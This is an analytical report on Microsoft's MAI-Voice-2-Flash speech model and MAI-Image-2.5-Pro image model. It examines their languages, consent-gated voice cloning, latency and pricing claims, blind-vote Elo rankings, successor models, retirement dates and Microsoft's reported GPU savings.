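Microsoft has not published the architecture or size of MAI-Voice-2-Flash, so outsiders can describe its inputs and outputs but not how it works internally. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives no parameter count or training method for the standard voice model, and the catalogue entry for Flash omits them too. The image model's card includes both.

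### From text to speech

A developer's software sends the model a text to read, in a format called Speech Synthesis Markup Language, which marks up text for speech much as HTML does for web pages. Microsoft's documentation, written in June for MAI-Voice-2, shows what a request contains:

- the text itself
- the name of a voice, such as "en-US-Harper:MAI-Voice-2", which combines the language and country, the speaker and the model
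- optionally, a style such as "excited" or "whispering", and a number for its strength.

The style is optional because, according to Microsoft, the models process the whole text and adapt tone and emotion to it. For example, "I'm sorry, that flight is full" should sound different from "You're booked!" without any instruction. In Flash, the developer can set the emotion for each turn of the conversation.

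The model returns mono audio at 24 kHz, or 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, which is enough for frequencies up to 12 kHz. A traditional phone line carries only 8,000 measurements per second, so callers on those lines won't hear all the detail the model produces.

### Languages and preset voices

The catalogue entry for Flash lists 15 languages and 18 locales. A locale is a language as people speak it in one country. English, Spanish and Portuguese have two locales each. The other twelve languages are Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Hungarian, Italian, Korean, Romanian, Russian, Thai and Turkish.

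Some of Microsoft's pages on the standard model, which has the same number of languages, give a different list. The model card lists Hindi twice and omits European Portuguese, apparently by mistake. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2-Preview*, a tutorial for developers, lists Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese and Vietnamese instead of Dutch, Hungarian, Romanian and Turkish. The catalogue is more likely to be right, because the June documentation names at least one preset voice for each of its 18 locales and none for the four languages that appear only in the tutorial.

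That documentation lists 46 preset voices for MAI-Voice-2, all licensed for commercial use. Six speak American English, but Australian English, European Spanish and European Portuguese have only one each. Many voices have 18 emotional styles, while twelve have none, including every Hungarian and Romanian voice. Microsoft describes Flash's library only as "curated" and licensed, so a company planning a Hungarian phone service would need to check what Flash offers before relying on emotion control.

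### Cloning a voice

With voice prompting, a developer supplies a short recording and the model generates speech in that voice without further training. A company could use this to make its phone agent sound like the actor in its advertisements.

Microsoft gives three ranges for the recording's length: 5 to 60 seconds in the catalogue entry for Flash, 10 to 120 seconds in the June documentation, and 10 to 60 seconds in *MAI-Voice-2*, its page about the standard model. A clip of 10 to 60 seconds fits all three. Microsoft recommends natural, conversational speech with moderate energy, and warns that the clip's quality greatly affects the result.

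Fraudsters could also use a tool that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio, so Microsoft restricts access to it. The model card sets out the procedure for MAI-Voice-2:

1. The developer applies to Microsoft for access.
2. Once approved, the developer uploads a recording of the speaker giving consent, together with the sample clip.
3. Microsoft's software creates a voice profile from them.
4. The developer uses that profile in later requests.

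OpenRouter lists the same two conditions for Flash, Microsoft's approval and the speaker's consent.

*Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (Microsoft AI, 2026) claims that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", which is probably too strong. A recorded consent statement is harder to fake than a ticked box, but a fraudster could clone someone's voice with another company's tool and use the clone to record the statement. Microsoft may well check for this, though the card doesn't describe how.

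### What "2x faster" means

When someone phones a voice agent, one program transcribes their words, a language model then writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The delays add up, and after a two-second pause the caller may think the line has failed or start talking again. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1*, a page on the models that followed, describes the aim as a reply quick enough that "it doesn't feel like a bot 'waiting to process.'"

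Microsoft AI claims that Flash is "2x faster" than MAI-Voice-2, but doesn't say what it measured, how long the text was or what hardware it used. The measure is the most important of these missing details. For phone calls, the important measure is latency. *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, calls this the time to first audio and includes any silence at the start of the clip. If the first piece of audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but begins with 250 milliseconds of silence, the time to first audio is 350 milliseconds.

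Another measure is throughput, the amount of text a model turns into speech per second. If two models both start speaking after half a second, but one finishes generating the same reply in four seconds and the other in two, the second has twice the throughput. The caller hears no difference as long as both generate speech faster than it plays.

OpenRouter publishes the median time before playback can start, which is closer to what callers experience. This was 0.88 seconds for Flash in late November and 1.06 seconds for the standard model at the start of December. Flash was therefore about 17 percent quicker, which is much less than a twofold speedup.

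Both claims could still be true, because OpenRouter's figures may include network time and other overhead that is the same for both models. If that overhead were 0.70 seconds, the models themselves would take 0.18 and 0.36 seconds, and Flash would be twice as fast, but the caller would save only 0.18 seconds. A developer who connects directly to Microsoft might have less overhead and so notice the difference more.

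### What a reply costs

Flash costs $15 per million characters of text and MAI-Voice-2 costs $22. The difference of $7 is 32 percent of the higher price.

A typical call-centre reply might be, "Your order left our warehouse this morning and should arrive on Thursday. Would you like me to text you the tracking number?" This has 124 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so it costs 124 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.00186 (about a fifth of a cent) with Flash and $0.00273 with MAI-Voice-2. Artificial Analysis assumes 825 characters a minute for English. At that rate, the reply lasts about nine seconds, and a minute of speech costs 1.2 cents with Flash and 1.8 cents with MAI-Voice-2.

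A million such replies would cost $1,860 instead of $2,728. The saving is useful to a large call centre but negligible to a small one, and transcription and the language model cost extra. These are list prices, not what Microsoft pays to run the model. Microsoft reports a GPU saving of up to 89 percent with the model in its own call-centre software.

### Listening tests

Microsoft AI has published four comparisons for this generation of voice models, and none of them covers the Flash model released in July.

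| Comparison | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-2 against MAI-Voice-1 | 72.1% preferred MAI-Voice-2, 27.9% MAI-Voice-1 | 2,500 listening tests |
| MAI-Voice-2 against human recordings | 45.5% preferred the model, 44% the human, 10.5% tied | 2,222 responses |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 against MAI-Voice-2 | 58.9% preferred MAI-Voice-2.1, 41.1% MAI-Voice-2 | 5,032 judgments |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 and 2.1-Flash against human recordings | 50.3% rated the models equally or more human-like, 49.7% the human | 4,000 listeners |

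The first result is a clear win, though it probably applies only to English, since MAI-Voice-1 supports no other language. The third is also too large to be chance, if the judgments came from enough different listeners, but the improvement is smaller, since listeners still preferred the older model in two out of five comparisons.

The comparisons with human recordings are harder to interpret. In the June test, the model's lead of 1.5 percentage points is within the range of chance. The test covered 11 of the 15 languages, with about 200 responses for each if Microsoft AI divided them evenly, which is too few to show whether the model does well in any particular language. Listeners also chose the voice they preferred, which doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart. If half liked a polished synthetic voice and half liked a natural one, they would split evenly even if everyone knew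 which was which.

In the later test, which Microsoft AI calls a Turing test, listeners did judge how human the voices sounded. But the 50.3 percent includes those who rated the two voices as equal. If a tenth of the answers were ties, as in June, only about 40 percent of listeners found the synthetic voice more human-like, against 49.7 percent for the real one. That would still be an impressive result, but not a draw. Microsoft AI also pooled the two models' results, so Flash might have done worse than the average.

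Microsoft AI says only that Flash, the July model, keeps the "natural prosody and high acoustic quality" of MAI-Voice-2 (prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech). It gives no figures to support this claim. A blind test of the two models on call-centre replies, played over a phone line, would be more useful to buyers than any of the four comparisons.

Independent rankings don't fill the gap. Artificial Analysis has listeners compare two unlabelled clips of the same text and computes Elo scores from their votes. Most of its published ratings come from a paid panel of native speakers. In November, its *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* put ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 first with a score of 1341. The summary of the ranking mentions no Microsoft voice model. OpenRouter shows scores from another ranking, Design Arena, for MAI-Voice-2 (1164 for text-to-speech and 1205 for realism) but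 none for Flash. Design Arena has its own scale, so these scores can't be compared with Eleven v4's.

The nearest thing to an outside test of Flash is a set of 12 short texts that OpenRouter ran through about three dozen speech models. Flash and MAI-Voice-2 ranked equally on seven of them, including a plain sentence, a long paragraph, and directions full of abbreviations and units. Flash did better on one, a line from an invoice with an amount, a date and a reference code. It did worse on four:

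| Text | Flash | MAI-Voice-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence testing punctuation | 35th | Tied 1st |
| Stage directions in brackets | Tied 18th | Tied 1st |
| Spanish sentence | 24th | 15th |
| English and Spanish in one sentence | Tied 23rd | Tied 1st |

OpenRouter doesn't explain the scoring next to these results. The many ties suggest that the scoring checks whether the speech contains the right words, not how natural it sounds. One text of each kind is also very little evidence. Still, a company with bilingual callers would have reason to test Flash on mixed sentences first. Microsoft AI advertises switching between Spanish and English as a feature of MAI-Voice-2, but the catalogue entry for Flash doesn't mention this feature.

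### Successor and retirement

By the end of November 2026, Microsoft was selling MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash at the same prices as their predecessors. Both new models support 23 languages. The eight added languages are Czech, Danish, Finnish, Indonesian, Norwegian, Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese.

Microsoft AI gives an inference time, the time the model itself spends computing, of about 45 milliseconds for MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash and about 550 for MAI-Voice-2.1. These figures are more informative than July's "2x faster", although it isn't clear whether they measure the time to the first sound or to the end of the clip. Callers will wait longer than 45 milliseconds in either case, because the network and other programs add delays. The new Flash is about twelve times as fast as MAI-Voice-2.1, compared with the twofold difference claimed in July, so Microsoft either made Flash much faster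 or measured something different.

OpenRouter lists December 31, 2026 as the retirement date for MAI-Voice-2-Flash. The date probably comes from Microsoft, because OpenRouter sends all requests for Flash to a single host, presumably Microsoft's Azure. The date may not apply to the standard MAI-Voice-2, since its OpenRouter page had no retirement warning on December 1.

Microsoft's own pages don't confirm it. The catalogue entry gives no retirement date, and the June version of Microsoft's retirement schedule, which predates the preview, lists no MAI voice models. Perhaps only OpenRouter is dropping the model. Developers who use Flash directly through Foundry should ask Microsoft, but would be wise to plan for the same date.

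A preview gives developers little protection. In a 2025 version of its lifecycle policy, Microsoft calls preview models "experimental in nature", reserves the right to change them, and doesn't guarantee that they will become finished products. Once Microsoft retires a model, requests to it return errors, so a phone agent that depended on it would stop speaking unless its developer had set up a replacement.

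Under the same policy, Microsoft commits to giving customers at least 30 days' notice before it closes a model to new deployments, and another 90 days before it shuts the model down. For a shutdown on December 31, the first notice would have been due by September 2, less than six weeks after the preview opened. The policy doesn't make clear whether a preview gets the full notice period.

Moving to MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash shouldn't be difficult, since the price is the same and at least one familiar voice, Harper, is available in the 2.1 family. Developers have to change the model name in each request and listen to the new output, because the same voice may pronounce a product name differently or pause in different places. Companies with a cloned voice should also check that their voice profile works with the new model. Saved recordings, such as phone menu announcements, will still play after the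 old model is gone.

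## Blind votes on image quality, and the price per image

Outsiders have barely tested MAI-Voice-2-Flash, but voters have compared MAI-Image-2.5-Pro with its rivals about 28,000 times without knowing which model made which picture. As of late September, there was no sign in these votes that Pro makes better pictures than the standard MAI-Image-2.5, which costs less than half as much. Microsoft's next model, MAI-Image-2.6, scored higher and costs less than both.

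Two organisations collect most of these votes. Arena, formerly LMArena, lets any visitor vote. Artificial Analysis mostly uses a panel recruited through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies.

### How votes become a score

In a blind vote, a person sees two pictures that different models made from the same prompt, and picks one. For editing, both models start from the same source picture and instruction. No voter compares every model with every other, so the sites combine the votes into Elo scores, a system that chess players have long used. If two models have scores A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is:

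P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model 400 points ahead should win ten votes out of eleven. The site chooses the scores so that these predictions fit its votes as closely as possible.

Most gaps on these lists are much smaller. In late September the standard MAI-Image-2.5 was 4 points ahead of Pro for text-to-image on Artificial Analysis. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−4/400)) = 1 / 1.977 = 0.506, so voters should prefer the standard model about 51 percent of the time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a bigger gap of 91 points between MAI-Image-2.6 and its predecessor at rendering text. That gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−91/400)) = 1 / 1.592 = 0.628, or about 63 percent, which is a clear improvement, though voters would still choose the older model's lettering more than a third of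 the time.

Each score has a margin of error, because a different group of voters would have voted slightly differently. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* gives Pro a score of 1107 ± 8, a 95 percent confidence interval from 1099 to 1115. About 95 percent of intervals calculated this way should contain the true score, which is the score that an unlimited number of similar votes would produce.

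Ranks can look more precise than they are. On May 22, the models ranked second to sixth on the editing list of Arena (2026) scored between 1387 and 1392. Arena gave all five a "rank spread" of 2 to 6, meaning that each could belong in any of those places.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predictions, so each site has to choose where to set its scale. Artificial Analysis fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. Arena's scores are higher. Its leading image editor had 1467 points in May, while the leader on Artificial Analysis had 1181 in September. Scores from the two sites therefore can't be compared directly. The standard MAI-Image-2.5 scored 1254 on Arena in May, and Pro scored 1099 on Artificial Analysis in September. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 155 points, which would mean that voters prefer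 the standard model 71 percent of the time, but the gap was only 4 points when both models were on the same list, as described above.

Subtracting scores from different dates is also unreliable, even on one site. A model's score can change even if the model stays the same, because new rivals bring new comparisons and the site may change its prompts or voters. Artificial Analysis, for example, counts public votes only if people cast them before January 1, 2026.

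### Arena's results are for the standard model

Microsoft entered a preview of the standard MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena in May, a week before Build. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) announced on May 26 that it had come third in text-to-image. According to an Arena post copied by the website traeai, the model scored 1,254, which was 72 points more than MAI-Image-2. A 72-point lead means that voters should prefer the new model to the old one about 60 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* put it level with Google's model but still clearly behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

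On June 2, Microsoft AI reported that the standard model was also second in image editing and published its win rates for 12 kinds of edit, based on votes from May 31 and June 1. It left out categories with fewer than 100 judged matches, which was reasonable, though a win rate based on 100 matches still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. It also left out every match in which voters rated both results poor. A buyer would want to know how many of those there were, because two models that both fail on a third of requests can have the same win rates as two that almost never fail.

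There is no sign that Pro ever took part in Arena's votes. Its model card gives no Arena ranking, although the standard model's card does. Pro is also missing from the top 15 for art prompts that Arena (2026) published on November 29, where the standard model was twelfth with 1,276 points and the fifteenth model had 1,258. Pro scored close to the standard model on Artificial Analysis, and a similar result on Arena would probably have put it in the top 15. It could be further down, but more likely Microsoft never entered it. Either way, the high Arena ranks from May and June belong to the cheaper standard model.

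### Pro's six days in first place

On August 19, Artificial Analysis announced that Pro had entered its editing list in first place and its text-to-image list in seventh, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1* (2026). On August 25, a preview of MAI-Image-2.6 replaced Pro at the top of the editing list and entered the text-to-image list in second place, according to the same outlet's *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026).

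By late September, Pro was ninth in editing and twelfth in text-to-image. The table gives the September scores from the editing list and from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with ranks in brackets. The scores have margins of error of 8 to 10 points either way.

| Model | Editing | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 1107 (9th) | 1099 (12th) |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (standard) | 1113 (7th) | 1103 (10th) |
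| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 1089 (14th) | 1033 (19th) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1135 (3rd) | 1148 (5th) |
| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1125 (4th) | 1105 (8th) |
| GPT Image 2 at high quality | 1122 (5th) | 1171 (3rd) |

In text-to-image, Pro had fallen from seventh to twelfth by September only because five models that joined the ranking after August 19 placed above it. They were two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, and Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.6 and 2.6-Flash.

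New models explain only half of Pro's fall in the editing ranking. Four had arrived above it, which should have left it fifth. The other four above it were already on the market in August: GPT Image 2, Meta's Muse Image, Google's Nano Banana 2 and the standard MAI-Image-2.5. Muse Image came out only in July, so it may have joined the ranking late, but that still leaves three to explain. Most likely, Pro's first score was a little too high. Early scores rest on fewer votes, and the top model in a close ranking has often had some luck. Artificial Analysis may also have changed its test between August and September.

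The September scores are a better guide because each of Pro's two results is based on about 14,000 comparisons. In editing, Pro was 6 points behind the standard model. The margins of the two scores combine to √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points behind to 5 ahead. Even with a 5-point lead, voters would prefer Pro's edit only 51 percent of the time. The text-to-image results allow at most a 7-point lead, which also works out to about 51 percent.

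Pro could still be better at the jobs Microsoft sells it for, such as exact lettering. An overall score averages many kinds of request, so it may not show an advantage on posters. But since the overall scores are about equal, any such advantage must be small or offset by slightly worse results elsewhere. Artificial Analysis scores different kinds of edit separately, so its figures for Pro on text would help a studio decide.

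### What the voters don't judge

Voters see two images without the models' names and choose the one they like better. Their votes are useful evidence about taste, and hiding the names makes the results hard for a developer to fake. But the prompts aren't the paying customer's own, and a quick choice between two images hardly tests the customer's other requirements.

Blind votes don't measure reliability. A vote compares one attempt by each model, while a studio cares about how many attempts it needs to get a usable result. A model that produces a superb picture half the time and a useless one otherwise could have the same score as a model that is always acceptable. Voters also have no picture to judge when a safety filter blocks a prompt. In the small test on Nate's Image Model Arena, filters blocked a quarter of the prompts given to the standard model.

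Accuracy is another. Suppose a company asks for a new background behind its coffee machine, and one model removes a button from the machine. A voter who has never seen the product may prefer that picture because the light is nicer, but the company can't use it. A map with misplaced cities or a label with the wrong ingredients can also look excellent. In its October announcement of the 2.6 models, Microsoft (2026) told business customers they still need to review pictures that must meet "factual, brand, or editorial requirements".

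Votes also don't measure speed, price or the terms of service. Voters compare two pictures side by side on a screen, so they may not notice a low pixel limit that would matter in print.

A studio can fill some of these gaps cheaply by running 100 of its own past briefs through Pro and the standard model, hiding the model names, and having its designers pick the version they would send to a client, or neither. The images would cost about $16 in total. A 55 to 45 split could easily be chance, but if the designers chose Pro 70 times out of 100, the studio would have better evidence for its own work than any public ranking.

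### From tokens to the price of a picture

Microsoft charges for images by the token, so the price of a picture depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens. For the standard model, fal, a company that resells access to AI models, lists about 1,024 output tokens per picture in *microsoft/mai-image-2.5/edit*, or one token for each block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 1024 × 1024 image.

Microsoft AI charges $106 per million output tokens for Pro. At the standard model's 1,024 tokens per image, one image would cost about $0.1085. Artificial Analysis lists Pro at $108.50 per 1,000 images, which matches, so Pro must use the same number of tokens per image as the standard model.

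| Model | Output price per million tokens | Tokens per picture | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | $106 | 1,024 | 10.9 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (standard) | $47 | 1,024 | 4.8 cents |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | $19.50 | 1,024 | 2.0 cents |
| GPT-Image-2, high quality | $30 | about 7,000 | 21.1 cents |
| GPT-Image-2, medium quality | $30 | about 1,300 | about 4 cents |

Customers also pay for the input they send to Pro, at $5 per million text tokens and $8 per million image tokens. A 100-token prompt adds 0.05 cents. If Microsoft counts a source picture as 1,024 tokens too, the picture adds 0.8 cents, and one edit with Pro comes to about 11.7 cents. These are list prices, not Microsoft's own GPU costs.

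For a studio, the price difference between Pro and the standard model is small. If its designers generate 1,000 pictures a month, including failed attempts, Pro costs $109 and the standard model $48. The extra $60 or so would pay for itself if Pro saved an hour or two of a designer's time. An online shop that generates a million pictures would pay about $109,000 with Pro, $48,000 with the standard model or $20,000 with Flash.

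Token prices alone are misleading, as the two GPT-Image-2 rows in the table show. According to *Introducing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), the model's image output costs $30 per million tokens, less than a third of Pro's price. But OpenAI counts tokens differently, and the count rises with the quality setting. Artificial Analysis lists a high-quality GPT-Image-2 picture at 21.1 cents (about 7,000 tokens at $30 per million), almost twice the price of a picture from Pro.

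At medium quality, GPT-Image-2 is instead the cheaper model. Arena lists its median cost at that setting as $0.04 per picture, well under half the price of Pro. The figure is rounded and covers the pictures Arena's users requested, so the token count in the table is approximate. A buyer has to look up the price and the score for the same setting, because the scores of 1122 and 1171 in the earlier table belong to the version that costs 21 cents, not the one that costs 4.

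Pro also has cheaper competitors from other companies. In September, Artificial Analysis listed Meta's Muse Image at $10 per 1,000 pictures, less than a tenth of Pro's price. Muse Image scored 1117 in editing and 1112 in text-to-image, a little higher than Pro in both.

### MAI-Image-2.6

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-2.6 on August 10, eighteen days after Pro's release. It entered Arena's text-to-image list in second place, 79 points above the standard MAI-Image-2.5, so voters should prefer it about 61 percent of the time. Its lead on Artificial Analysis in September was smaller, at 45 points for text-to-image and 22 points for editing, which gives expected preference rates of 56 and 53 percent.

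Developers could use MAI-Image-2.6 and a Flash version in Foundry from September 4. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) reported that the model ranked second on both Arena lists that day, and first in editing and second in text-to-image on Artificial Analysis. By late September it had dropped to third in editing and fifth in text-to-image on Artificial Analysis, but only because new models had passed it. Two OpenAI models released that month were ahead of it in both categories, and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was ahead in text-to-image.

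Artificial Analysis puts the price at 3.9 cents per picture for MAI-Image-2.6 and about 2 cents for its Flash version. Flash costs less than a fifth as much as Pro. It scored about the same as Pro in text-to-image and 18 points higher in editing, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Microsoft AI reported that Flash generates pictures 2.8 times as fast as GPT-Image-2 at medium quality.

Arena gives a much higher median cost for MAI-Image-2.6, $0.09 per picture, plausibly because its pixel limit is 2.25 times that of the 2.5 models. If the number of tokens rises in proportion, a full-size picture costs 2.25 × 3.9 = 8.8 cents.

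Microsoft AI also claimed "the best price-per-Elo performance in the world" for MAI-Image-2.6. This claim is hard to interpret because Elo scores have no natural zero, so a price divided by a score depends on where the site set its scale. On the September editing list, Muse Image would beat MAI-Image-2.6 by that measure anyway, since it cost about a quarter as much and scored only 18 points lower.

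### MAI-Image-2.7

A preview of MAI-Image-2.7 followed on October 27. At first it could only edit pictures, and Microsoft hadn't set a price. It came second on the Artificial Analysis editing list with 1,193 points, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, according to the Chinese news report *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (凤凰网, 2026). Its biggest lead was in changing scenes and styles, where it was 24 points ahead of the next-best model.

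Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced the finished version, which also generates pictures from text, on November 17. The next day, 杨 (2026) reported in *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场* that it had entered public preview in Foundry at about $35 per 1,000 pictures, with a Flash version at about $10. Flash costs about a cent per picture, less than a tenth of Pro's price.

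MAI-Image-2.7 ranked first in editing on Artificial Analysis with 1215 points, 4 ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst. A 4-point lead means winning about 51 percent of votes, which could easily be chance if the margins of error were similar to September's, so it is safer to call the two models level.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.7* puts the new model 65 points above MAI-Image-2.6 at launch. The gap is 80 points if the new model's score of 1215 is compared with MAI-Image-2.6's September score of 1135. The older model's score must have risen by about 15 points between September and the launch without any known change to the model, so it is better to compare only scores from the same day.

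Microsoft AI also advertises MAI-Image-2.7 at 20 percent of the price of GPT Image 2.6. That comparison uses OpenAI's most expensive setting, "max", and Microsoft itself cautioned, according to 杨, that such comparisons depend on the configuration, the task and the test. On Arena's November list for art prompts, which includes the medium setting, OpenAI's models do much better on price:

| Model | Arena score, art prompts | Median cost per picture |
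|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,422 | $0.04 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (medium) | 1,418 | $0.05 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | 1,376 | $0.03 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (medium) | 1,372 | $0.02 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,333 | $0.09 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (standard) | 1,276 | $0.05 |

MAI-Image-2.7 is fourth on this list. It is still good value, because no other model has both a higher score and a lower price. But Sunburst at medium quality costs less than twice as much, rather than five times as much, and Flare is cheaper with almost the same score. The list covers generating art from text, while Microsoft AI's claim is about editing, so the ranking doesn't contradict it.

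### Where Pro stands now

Pro is still a preview, as far as Microsoft's documents show. Microsoft (2026) lists the same version of Pro in the September edition of its guide to the image models as it did at launch. On October 27, Microsoft moved MAI-Image-2.6 and its Flash version out of preview, but not Pro.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a retirement date for Pro, though it tends to drop older image models quickly. MAI-Image-2 and its cheaper version were in the June guide but were gone by September, five months after they opened to every developer. Their removal suggests that Microsoft no longer wants new customers to choose them, though it doesn't mean the models have been shut down.

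Neither MAI-Image-2.6 nor MAI-Image-2.7 came with a Pro version. In October Microsoft recommended MAI-Image-2.6 for complex edits, text rendering and "polished final campaign assets", almost exactly the work it had recommended Pro for in July. A studio that switched from Pro to MAI-Image-2.6 would pay 64 percent less for a picture of the same size and could use up to five reference images in one edit.

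## Microsoft's measurements from its own products

Microsoft can measure how its models perform when people use them for their own work, whereas in a blind vote, strangers compare pictures they don't need. It can track how many edits people keep, how long they wait, and how much processor time each request takes. Microsoft AI published five such figures on July 23, in the post that announced the two new models. The image figures come from a cheaper model related to Pro. The five figures make it likely that Microsoft saves money by running its own models, but they don't show how much it saves overall.

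### Which model runs where

Six days after the announcement, Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, discussed most of the same deployments in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*. He credited the image work to MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, whereas Microsoft AI had credited it to "MAI-Image-2.5".

| Product | What the model does there | Model, according to Microsoft AI, July 23 | Model, according to Suleyman, July 29 |
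|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | Makes and edits pictures by default | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash |
| PowerPoint | Edits pictures (image-to-image) | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash |
| OneDrive | Edits photos by default in "key" scenarios | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | Speaks to callers | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | MAI-Voice-2-Flash |
| Azure Voice Live, a service for building voice agents | Speaks, if the developer chooses it | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Not mentioned |

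Pro doesn't appear in either column.

In July 2026, Microsoft AI described Bing Image Creator as "100% in-house by default", which leaves open whether users can still choose an OpenAI model. In November 2025, the site had a menu where users could pick MAI-Image-1 or one of two OpenAI models, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). Microsoft AI gave no measurements for Bing or Voice Live.

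PowerPoint users have been able to choose between image models since May, according to Microsoft's roadmap entry *PowerPoint* (2026). Pictures generated there may therefore come from another company's model, even though a Microsoft model is "in production in PowerPoint".

The table covers July. In August Microsoft AI planned to bring MAI-Image-2.6 to Foundry "and other products", so some products in the table may have changed models since.

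### Standard or Flash?

A developer who wants to match OneDrive's results in another app needs to know which of the two accounts is right. Flash's list price is less than half the standard model's.

Taken literally, the July 23 post refers to the standard model. In June, Microsoft AI had used the two names for different models and said that MAI Image 2.5 was live in PowerPoint and coming to OneDrive. Microsoft also lists PowerPoint and OneDrive Photos in the standard model's card.

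But Suleyman's post is later and more specific, and Microsoft AI sells Flash for this sort of high-volume work. There is also evidence from outside the company. Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Images Tested* (2026), published on July 31, found four image models in PowerPoint's menu: MAI Image 2.5 Flash, GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5 and Flux.2 Flex. The menu did not include the standard MAI-Image-2.5 or Pro.

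Microsoft AI probably used "MAI-Image-2.5" on July 23 as the name of the family, and the model in use is probably Flash, at least in PowerPoint. Microsoft could instead have switched from the standard model to Flash between the two posts, but this is unlikely because both posts give the same savings in PowerPoint and the same increase in OneDrive's save rate, and a different model would hardly have produced identical figures. For Bing and OneDrive, the only evidence is Microsoft's two conflicting statements. A later version of the July 23 post still names MAI Image 2.5.

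The family name probably doesn't include Pro here, although it could. Microsoft AI described the models running in its products as "the models we previewed at Build", and it didn't show Pro there. Pro's model card lists only Foundry and the Playground. The OneDrive figures must come from use before July 23, the day Pro opened to the public.

### How Pro got the credit

A hurried reader can easily mistake "MAI-Image-2.5" for an abbreviation of "MAI-Image-2.5-Pro", because the post introduces Pro before it lists the products.

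Thurrott, the technology news site that placed Pro in all three products, also reported that Bing Image Creator ran on Pro "end-to-end", although Microsoft AI named MAI-Image-2.5 as the model for Bing. The article later correctly gives MAI-Image-2.5 as the model for PowerPoint and OneDrive, so readers would naturally conclude that the two names refer to the same model. It also misidentifies Rob Reilly of WPP as a Microsoft executive and attributes to him a sentence written by Microsoft AI.

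Other outlets gave the same impression. In Turkey, the headline of CHIP Online's *Bing'den PowerPoint'e kadar her yerde kullanılacak* (2026) said Microsoft's most powerful image model would be used everywhere from Bing to PowerPoint. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models it says cut costs* credits the right model in its text, but a news aggregator ran it under a summary saying that the two new models power Bing, Excel, Copilot and Dynamics.

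Microsoft has not published a GPU cost for Pro, its most expensive image model, but these versions lead readers to think that Pro is the one that saves Microsoft money.

### Up to 84 percent in PowerPoint

For only one of its five figures did Microsoft AI name the model it was comparing with.

| Product | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | GPU cost down "up to 84%" | GPT-Image-2, at an unstated quality setting |
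| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | GPU cost down "up to 89%" | Not stated |
| OneDrive | Save rate up 26% | Not stated |
| OneDrive | P95 latency down about 25% | Not stated |
| OneDrive | 2.5 times the efficiency at medium load | Not stated |

The GPU cost of a picture is the hourly price of running a GPU divided by the number of pictures it makes in that hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU costs $4 an hour. A model that makes 64 pictures an hour costs 6.25 cents per picture. A model that makes 400 costs 1 cent per picture, which is 84 percent less. An 84 percent saving therefore means Microsoft can make about six times as many pictures for the same money.

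That is the best case, and "up to" doesn't indicate how often it occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each edit costs 100 units with GPT-Image-2, while with the Microsoft model a fifth of the edits cost 16 units and the rest cost 60. The Microsoft model's average is then 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 60 = 51.2 units, an overall saving of about 49 percent. If only one edit in a hundred reached the best case, the saving would be about 40 percent, and Microsoft could still truthfully advertise "up to 84%".

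Bloomberg's report, printed as The Star's *Microsoft is replacing OpenAI image models in PowerPoint, Bing* (2026), omits the "up to". It reports Suleyman as saying that MAI models are about 85 percent cheaper to run in PowerPoint, and he may have put it that way in the interview. His own post of July 29 keeps the "up to". It also puts the savings across the company's new models at 50 to 90 percent "in many cases", which places 84 percent near the top of that range.

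The figure covers only edits to existing pictures. Microsoft AI gave no figure for slides and pictures that PowerPoint makes from text alone. The saving also doesn't apply when a user picks GPT-Image-2 or Flux from the menu.

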